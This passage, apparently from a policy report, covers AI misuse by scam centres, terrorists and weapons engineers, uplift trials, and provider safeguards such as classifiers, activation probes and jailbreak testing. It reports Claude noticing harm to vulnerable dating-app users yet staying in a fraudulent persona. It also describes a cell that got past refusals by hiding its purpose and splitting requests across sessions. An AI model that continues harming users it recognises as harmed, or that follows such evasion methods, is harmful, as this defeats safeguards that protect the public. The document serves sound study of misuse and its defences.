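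Cheap monitoring can also produce many false accusations. Suppose a model screens a million people, of whom 1% oppose the government, and it labels 95% of opponents and 95% of everyone else correctly. It will flag 9,500 opponents and 49,500 other people, so about 84% of the people flagged will not be opponents. A company that misjudged this many customers would soon notice the lost sales, but a security service may never discover its errors, and the people it flags have little chance to correct them.

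### Scams that run on conversation

Fraud depends on trust, but a scammer can build it with one victim at a time. OpenAI divides a typical scam into the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). A model can write messages for all three stages, but the scammer still has to get the first message to someone likely to reply.

One Cambodian operation bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of invented tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. Their messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at once and took in thousands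 of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify the figures.

A second Cambodian network posed as law firms that helped fraud victims recover their money. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation, including requests to make replies sound like an American lawyer. This is a real help to a group that can't write fluent English, and it takes no unusual prompting skill. OpenAI banned both groups, but the problem continued. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 the company banned more accounts linked to scams in the Cambodian city of Poipet, including romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls.

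Automation went much further in a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, roughly 169,000 a day. If a human worker could send 1,000 messages in a shift, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to send as many.

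The personas kept users chatting, which used up a message allowance they could refill by buying coins. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, so the fraud wasn't visible in any single conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but stayed in character.

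The studio still needed people to make live video calls or follow users back on social media when users became suspicious, and about one profile in four belonged to a gig worker who could do this. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send. The studio also needed to stay in the app stores, so it hid parts of its apps from the stores' reviewers.

Provider reports don't show whether a model gains trust better than the person it replaces. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* for scams that build a romantic relationship before pushing a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders and five victims, and found that scam organisations already used language models widely. Structured conversation made up 87% of the work, which suggests that models could take over much more of it.

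The researchers then ran a week-long experiment in which participants chatted with both human operators and an AI agent without knowing which was which. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. Complying with a request in an experiment is much less risky than sending savings to a stranger, so the gap could be smaller in a real scam. But the result is evidence against the idea that automated scams must be less convincing. Even if they were slightly less convincing, a scam centre might accept that if the conversations cost almost nothing.

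### Which cases become public

These cases can't show how common any kind of misuse is, because most come from companies describing misuse of their own products, and Anthropic picked the most notable ones. A shop owner who writes 20 fake reviews a week is unlikely to appear in such a report, even if thousands of people do the same.

How investigators find operations also affects the sample. The Central African case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and OpenAI started looking into the Godsin articles after a lead from Meta. Providers may be more likely to notice operations that have already attracted outside attention, which would make the published cases look more successful than the rest. Careless operators are also easier to identify. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their locations with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their employers in conversation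 with Claude.

Other gaps could make operations look less effective than they are. A provider can't see an operation once it is live, so it has to search the internet for text that matches the drafts, which is hard if someone has edited the text or posted it in a private group. Anthropic couldn't find all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi operator's fake news, for example. The Istanbul company's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for a senior Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify the numbers.

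A provider may also see only a small part of a group's work with AI. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that made its YouTube videos with other companies' tools. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, but most had no engagement and none seemed to come from its models.

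Social media companies hold much of the missing evidence, since they can see who viewed a post and which accounts worked together. Matching their records with the providers' would allow many more comparisons like the one between Rybar's tweets. Persuasion would be harder to measure, because even complete viewing records don't show what people thought of a post.

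## How much do prompted models help terrorists and would-be weapon makers?

Terrorist movements mostly use AI for the same tasks as other propagandists do, such as writing, translating and making videos. A more serious worry is that a chatbot could help someone plan an attack or build a weapon. Evidence on this risk comes from court cases, tests of chatbots and experiments with volunteers.

### Propaganda, translation and advice to supporters

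In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse got GPT-3 to imitate extremist posts as a test of what a movement might one day do. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, which killed more than 130 people, Islamic State supporters circulated a bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader, according to the terrorism researcher Sara Harmouch in Asia Times.

The newsreader got a lot of attention but didn't become a standard format. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) reports that ordinary audio, video and image editing remained the main way to make terrorist propaganda, and that most AI-generated Islamic State material came from supporters, not official accounts. The far right used AI images more widely, but still not much. In the first five months of 2025, about 2% of posts on X by various British far-right groups and personalities contained AI-generated content.

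Translation is a more obvious gain for a group with few staff. The United Nations reported in July 2025 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, used AI tools to translate its messages into several languages. A movement that recruits across borders constantly needs translation, and prompting a model to do it takes no special skill.

Supporters also help one another with prompts. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) cites Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, a company that works against online threats. They found extremists on messaging channels sharing prompts and links to conversations, discussing how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The same division of labour helps other small groups, but these supporters are loosely connected and have no manager.

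The evidence on recruitment is much weaker. Wells found little sign that AI had caused a surge in terrorist material, helped it reach new kinds of people or made propaganda more appealing. Klein suggests that chatbots may instead agree with a user's grievances and encourage what the person already believes. If so, someone could move towards violence in a private conversation without any extremist group planning it or writing a prompt.

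Chatbots may also be doing some of the coaching that groups once did. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that Islamic State used to rely on "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers online and urged them to attack. Some lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT for that support. Dass does not think chatbots have replaced human planners.

### How al-Qaeda and Islamic State differ

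Harmouch compared the propaganda, guides and strategic writing of Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Islamic State built its project around a caliphate that it wanted to hold and display at once, so it rewards people who produce visible effects now. Al-Qaeda expects a war lasting generations, in which endurance will eventually beat better technology.

The June 2025 issue of *Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch, shows the group's haste. It declared learning about AI a religious duty for every Muslim, a label jihadist writers often apply to defensive war. It also gave supporters practical advice, including warnings about surveillance and deepfakes. The publisher later withdrew the label, reportedly because other jihadist groups had ridiculed it, but kept the advice.

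The pro-al-Qaeda Anaziat Foundation took a more academic interest in AI. In 2025, it published six instalments of Western strategic writing in Arabic translation, including texts on whether AI changes the nature of war. The series did not reject AI, but it repeatedly discussed human will and endurance, in which al-Qaeda believes it has the advantage. Other al-Qaeda-linked channels argued over whether using AI for religious research was a sign of ignorance.

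These differences matter less in practice. An al-Qaeda-linked outlet published its own chatbot guide in 2024, a year before the *Voice of Khorasan* article, and Harmouch found that affiliates and supporters of both movements use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning. Her sources are also mostly material the movements and their supporters chose to publish. A translated essay shows what interested its editor, but a cell preparing an attack may never have read it.

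### A test of 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presented a benchmark of how chatbots respond to requests for help with terrorism. The London non-profit gave 27 leading models almost 2,500 single prompts based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

To judge usefulness, the testers ran equivalent web searches with an AI agent, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. In a separate count of refusals, models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then gave the content. Only about a third of all responses were useful, so some of the 43% that were not full refusals added little to a web search.

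Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Whether a model was open or closed did not predict its rank, except for two models without safeguards, which complied with nearly everything. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third in some categories that developers seem to have thought about less. Changing only the stated purpose of a request also changed the results.

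The test averaged about 93 prompts per model across 26 kinds of misuse, or three or four prompts for each kind. That is too few to distinguish models with similar ranks, but enough to show that many models give some help.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor because its testers wrote only in English, never followed up after a refusal and covered 26 of the 151 uses on their list. The claim is reasonable for how much help a persistent user could extract, but it doesn't apply to how much an attacker would gain, because nobody tried to act on the answers. The prompts also came from specialists who knew what to ask, whereas a beginner may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer.

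The result looks more alarming than AISI's. AISI also compared models with web searches, but found that the models gave minimal overall help with complex crimes. Both results could be right, because the tests used different tasks and standards, and a response can add something useful to a web search without providing most of what a complex crime requires.

### What a case in the tracker proves

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks publicly known plots and attacks, including mass violence and violent extremism as well as terrorism, in which someone used AI for practical help. Its tracker lists more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools. The organisation links these cases to more than 70 deaths.

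Proof that an attacker used a chatbot while preparing does not show that the attack would otherwise have failed or that anyone died because of the chatbot. For example, the November 2025 car bombing in Delhi killed 11 people, and Indian investigators allege that the cell employed an engineer who researched explosives with YouTube and ChatGPT, according to Asia Times. Even if a court accepts this, it would still be unclear how much ChatGPT helped someone who had technical training and was also watching videos on the subject.

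Wells looked at three incidents from 2025, in Las Vegas, Finland and New York, and concluded that none appeared to show AI giving the attacker anything hard to get by other means. It was also unclear whether at least two of them were terrorism.

A rise in terrorism cases involving chatbots may only reflect the growing popularity of chatbots. Suppose 100 people carry out attacks in a year, and 30 of them normally ask a chatbot questions they once typed into a search engine. Investigators would find chatbot use in 30 attacks even if it had made no difference to any of them. If the share of habitual users doubled, so would the number of cases. Wells predicted in 2025 that AI would appear in more terrorism prosecutions for this reason, even without any major change in how terrorists used it.

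Better evidence of causation would come from an attacker who had failed before using a model, or from a chat log in which the model corrected a mistake that would have stopped the attack. Such logs may exist, but security agencies often don't publish them, according to DW. The tracker also misses attackers who deleted their conversations or whose use of AI never became public. It may therefore undercount the use of AI while making its effect look larger than it is.

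Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, but argues that models make the search faster and easier. He also argues that a patient conversation is more dangerous than a manual because it amounts to having a coach. Dass doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more common, but expects more attacks to involve it. The coaching argument is harder to dismiss, because a beginner with a manual has no one to ask when something goes wrong, but a test that uses single prompts can't settle whether it is right.

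### Why adoption has been slow

Sceptics ask why terrorists haven't used models more if they are so useful. Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who adopted AI faster and with clearer results, especially in fraud. He considers several explanations for the difference and finds most of them weak. Cost and skill shouldn't be much of an obstacle, because many tools are free and easy to use. Content moderation is unlikely to block AI-generated propaganda while letting so much other propaganda through. Rigid hierarchies may hold back a group like al-Qaeda, but long-established criminal organisations have adopted AI despite their own hierarchies.

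The remaining possible explanations are ideology and a lack of need. Criminals will generally use whatever makes money, while a religious movement may worry that machine-written teaching lacks authority. Terrorists in the regions worst affected by terrorism may also find their existing methods good enough.

Some terrorism scholars argue that attackers have usually preferred cheap, familiar and reliable tools, such as knives and vehicles, to advanced technology, and that warnings about terrorists with exotic weapons have often proved exaggerated. In their view, AI makes some existing activities more efficient but has not fundamentally changed what terrorists can do.

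Terrorists' historical preference for simple tools is a better reason to doubt that they will adopt unusual weapons than to doubt that they will adopt chatbots. Chatbots are cheap, familiar and easy to use, so people who like simple tools should be quick to use them for research. Terrorists' slower adoption of AI compared with organised criminals may also reflect the work they do more than any reluctance to use it, since a romance scam consists mostly of conversation, which a model does well, while a stabbing requires little.

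Wells also relies mainly on public evidence, and propaganda is far easier to see than private research. He wrote in September 2025, and DW reports that by December, analysts at the publication Militant Wire had noted a rise during the year in cases where extremists used AI to plan, research or prepare attacks. Movements may be slow to change how they work even while individual supporters quickly get used to asking chatbots for help.

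### What a prompt can't supply

A model should help most where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. A poor group has more to learn than a rich one and so might gain more from a model, but it usually also lacks materials, practice and a safe place to work, and it must keep the project secret.

A group's chance of success is roughly k × m × s × h, where k is the chance that it knows what to do, m the chance that it can get the materials, s the chance that it has the practical skill and h the chance that it stays hidden. This treats the four as independent, which is not quite true. If a model raised k from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance of success would rise from 0.3% to 0.9% for a poor group with m = 0.2, s = 0.1 and h = 0.5, and from 8.4% to 25.2% for a group with m = 0.8, s = 0.7 and the same h.

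The model triples both groups' chances, but the better-equipped group gains nearly 17 percentage points and the poorly equipped one gains 0.6. In reality, a well-equipped group often already has experts, so it has less to learn. The most worrying group has materials, skill and secrecy but lacks a particular piece of knowledge. Small gains could still matter if many poorly equipped groups tried.

The calculation also shows why models may add little to simple attacks. Almost everyone knows how to use a knife, so k is already close to 1. For more complex attacks, a model that coaches well might improve practical skill as well as knowledge, making the effect larger than the example suggests. But asking a hosted chatbot for help can make a plot easier to discover, because the provider may see the conversation and investigators may recover it later.

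### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Controlled trials can test how far a model makes up for missing skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled parts of the work of making a virus.

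All participants first had four hours of training in using language models, including prompt engineering. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial mostly measured how much they could help a beginner, not how well their safeguards worked. Participants could ask follow-up questions for weeks, which makes the trial a much better test of coaching than a single prompt would be.

The models did not produce the expected improvement. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models were more successful at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

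Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is therefore much better evidence against a large uplift than against a modest one.

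Forecasters had also been too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts were that 12% of participants would finish without a model and 27% with one. One reason to expect a large effect was that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems.

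### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because copying a technique is easier than following a description of it.

The beginners may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with access to a model never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. But more prompting alone probably wouldn't have helped much, because heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

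Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a third reason: the models often gave wrong advice. They went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task in which people chose materials on a computer before using them. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with models had chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. So 41% of the people who could have succeeded did, about twice the rate the original analysis had suggested.

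Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. This could matter a great deal to small groups, because they would depend less on having a member who is good at prompting. A new trial with volunteers would be needed to measure how much the better advice would raise success rates.

Scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that a beginner can learn basic techniques in weeks, while the judgement needed to solve new problems takes years. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the people without models taught themselves to grow cells. Even so, about 94% of all participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, although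 they had an equipped laboratory and materials. A real group would have to find both without attracting attention.

The trial's volunteers did not need to hide their work, but they had less reason to persist than a committed extremist would. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people who ran the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

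### Better answers and better plans

Models help beginners much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Novices with access to models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

Novices were about 3.4 times as accurate with models as without them. The study's claim of "4.16 times more accurate" uses an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right, not the share of right answers. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, though the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

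Models gave no advantage on one of the longer problems, where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to understand the paper rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the uplift on other problems came from models helping people find the right information. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were probably asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

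Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants who met a refusal might not have mentioned it, and because the tasks were benchmark questions, many of which a legitimate student could have asked.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger test of planning in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts write fictional plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some participants had only internet search, some used an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan with search and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. In every scenario except the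 nuclear one, the fictional attacker was a lone man with $7,500.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale and passed a statistical test, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts judged that between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon, contained expert-level instruction. Good instruction from a model therefore didn't guarantee a plan much better than one written with a search engine.

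Amazon then changed the model, and in a further test it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about what might have happened. Experts reading a plan might miss a flaw that would stop a real attacker.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial in which novices planned biological work with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the evidence is weak. The sample was small, one result was an outlier, and the differences were not statistically significant. The trial also compared the two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much more either one helps than a search engine.

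These trials tested beginners, who may not gain the most from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of having a model, but they could check this on only one task, and nearly all their participants were beginners. GovAI calls for trials with experts, which would be harder to design.

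### Weapons engineers who used Claude

The weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report mostly involve people with training. In one case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

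The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic blocked many of the cell's requests, but others got through, partly because the members hid the purpose of their work and spread it over many sessions. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

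Anthropic also found a small team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones designed to choose targets and strike without human approval. Anthropic judged the team to be freelancers, not part of the state, and couldn't confirm their claim of government funding. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so most of its requests to Claude would have looked like any other programming job. The team got as far as testing parts of the system on real hardware.

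Both groups already had expertise and equipment but lacked programmers. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a model helps most when a group is missing only one thing. Claude gave the consultant in Mali the same kind of help. The failed rocket test shows that a group can have working software tools and still not have a working weapon. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded one.

None of the five biological cases in the report involved a known terrorist group. The people involved were all working scientists, several on state-supported projects, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. In one case, a reseller's customer used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and it described access to a secure laboratory.

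Anthropic published only selected cases, so this doesn't prove that no extremist has tried. A trained scientist with a laboratory can check a model's advice and act on it, which most of the novices in the trials could not do. They can also ask for help in the ordinary language of research. Anthropic regards openly stated bad intentions as a sign that someone is probably not very sophisticated, so the users who could do the most with a model may be the hardest to tell from legitimate ones.

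## What can providers change in the model and its filters?

A provider can guard against dangerous requests both while training a model and after deploying it. If someone who knows little chemistry asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical, the result depends on what the model learned in training, whether it learned to refuse, and which detectors the provider runs on the request, the model's internal calculations and the answer.

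### What the model learns

A provider can remove texts about dangerous subjects from the training data, so that the model never learns how to purify the chemical. In principle, no prompt could then extract the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes early evidence that filtering can keep harmful abilities out of a model while preserving harmless ones, but it is still unclear how precise or effective filtering can be in practice.

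Filtering training data happens once, before or during training, so it adds no computation to each answer. However, the resulting gap in the model's knowledge affects every user, including chemists with a good reason to ask. Filtering also can't stop a group that already has a document that was filtered out from putting it in the prompt. Nor does it prevent misuse that relies on general skills, such as translating or writing a polite letter, because a model without those skills would be of little use to anyone.

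### What the model refuses

Providers also fine-tune their models to refuse some requests. They train a model on examples of good refusals, or reward it for answers that people rate as safe or that meet written safety rules, until a refusal is the most probable response to a request like the one about the chemical. Once in use, the model needs no extra software to make these refusals.

A model can also give a partial answer. It might explain why the chemical is restricted and what to do after an accident, but leave out how to purify it. A student still learns something from this, but a malicious user may be able to supply what is missing.

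Refusal training alone is weak against people trying to get round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model on attempts to get past its safeguards on chemical weapons, and it refused only 14% of them. These were all jailbreak attempts, so the result doesn't show how often the model would refuse plainly worded dangerous questions.

### The classifier on the request

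Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic added separate classifiers to catch what refusal training misses. They started with a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers for each category, and software translated and rephrased them for variety. The researchers fine-tuned other language models on these samples to distinguish forbidden from permitted content. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add to the list and generate new samples.

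The request classifier scores each prompt, and the system refuses those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. The classifier can miss a request whose danger becomes clear only in the answer. It also covers only the subjects it was trained to detect, so one trained on chemical weapons won't flag a request for a phishing email.

### The detector inside the model

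As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe uses these numbers to estimate the probability that an exchange is harmful. It calculates p = σ(w · a + b), where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a probe in the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal. A probe takes very little compute because it uses activations the model has already calculated. In the paper's worked example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

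The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than either did alone.

The probe's main weakness was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so the new system uses it to decide which exchanges need a closer look. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores. Like the request classifier, a probe covers only the kinds of harm in its training examples.

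### The classifier on the answer

If the request passes the earlier checks, the model starts to write and a classifier updates its score of the answer with each new token, so the system can stop the answer mid-sentence. Checking only finished answers would be simpler, but every user would wait longer to see anything.

The answer classifier in the 2025 system scored the answer without the request, so it could miss text whose meaning depended on the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both of the older classifiers with one that scores the request and answer together. The new classifier used 50% more compute, so they put one that used less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first-stage classifier with the probe.

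The table compares these systems with Anthropic's re-creation of the 2025 system. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. A method counted as a serious weakness if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
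|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created 2025 system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer scored together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds about 29 times less computation than the re-created 2025 system. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If the re-created system added about the same, the newest one would add less than 1%. Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction compares the newest system with the one in the table that adds the most computation.

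The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the 2025 system's rate, they would have found about four. But if the new system were no better and the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

### How much stronger safeguards have become

The biggest concern is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on most forbidden requests on a subject. A beginner who found one could ask follow-up questions much as if the model had no safeguards.

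Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would get an early version of their system to answer all ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but it was not the version people had tested for 3,000 hours.

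Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing the newest system either. But experts outside the reward programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The UK AI Security Institute has also found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to find. It compared safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards with a known method, and more than seven hours to develop a new method for the second. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, which matters for small groups without such an expert.

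These figures come from two models and one of the best-defended subjects, so they don't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. The institute got past safeguards much more easily in most other subjects. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097), and the effort a provider put into its defences mattered more.

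More recent tests also show large differences between companies. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same automated attacks on four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but little expertise. Skilled attackers found many more weaknesses in some models.

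Someone may still be able to get past the safeguards even after a strong result in these tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the British institute's testers had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

### Requests that look harmless

The fraud crew in the housing charity example is much harder to stop, because it only wants a friendly message about a deposit refund. No training data filter would remove the model's ability to write one, and nothing in the request justifies a refusal. If a thousand letting agents ask for the same message, a classifier that sees only the text will give their requests the same score as the crew's. It can block all of them or none, and a better classifier working from the same text would have the same limit.

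Much of what small groups need is ordinary code, translation or formatting, which helps explain why Talos found that safeguards did little to stop the hackers whose logs it studied.

Users sometimes ask a model to do a harmless task with harmful material. Chu, Qu and colleagues studied this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026). They had an uncensored model write 1,357 harmful passages in categories such as hate and violence, combined each passage with nine everyday tasks, and gave the resulting prompts to nine models. OpenAI's moderation software then labelled each response as harmful or harmless.

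Models gave harmful responses 51% of the time on average when asked to translate the passage, 40% when asked to summarise it and 32% when asked to polish it. The rate was only 7% when they were asked to write new posts on its topic, probably because they had to produce more of the content themselves. Across all nine tasks, the rate was 4% for Llama 3, 36% for GPT-5.2, 39% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44% for Qwen3. The much older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 22%, lower than GPT-5.2's, so newer models do not always give fewer harmful responses.

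One likely reason is that refusal training focuses on harmful tasks. Chu and colleagues checked 500 examples from a large public set of safety training data and found none that resembled a translation request. They also found that models could often identify harmful material when told to check for it. In a smaller test with 94 hateful passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all of them when given only the translation request. When it had to do a safety check first, its rate fell to 28%, and that of the other five models tested fell below 5%.

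A provider could build such a check into its models, or run a separate detector on the material. The four detectors in the study stopped nearly all the passages in the simplest test. With more realistic documents, OpenAI's moderation software let through at most about 5%, but the three versions of Meta's Llama Guard often missed the harmful material.

These rates don't measure how often models help someone do harm. A translated hate leaflet counts as harmful whether a recruiter or a content moderator asked for it. The moderation software also agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time. The user already has the text, so the model mainly helps it reach more people.

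Chu and colleagues argue that models should behave like professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. But journalists, courts and researchers need accurate translations of extremist texts, and a model that always refused to translate such texts would be useless for that work.

### Where providers apply the strictest filters

Filters cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, so providers apply the strictest ones where they think a model could contribute to very serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

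Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". For these models, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. A separate threshold covers models that could help well-funded teams develop new weapons.

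OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a threshold based on help to beginners. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the wording. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't become harder to reach as rival chatbots improve.

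The commentary's objection is that OpenAI doesn't say what share of novices would have to succeed, so it could be 0.01% or all of them. Even with a clear number, the threshold would be hard to test, as the inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber attacks depends on what the model can do, not on the user's skill. A model meets the threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol is at this level. In August, the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the higher "Critical" level, at which a model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human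 help.

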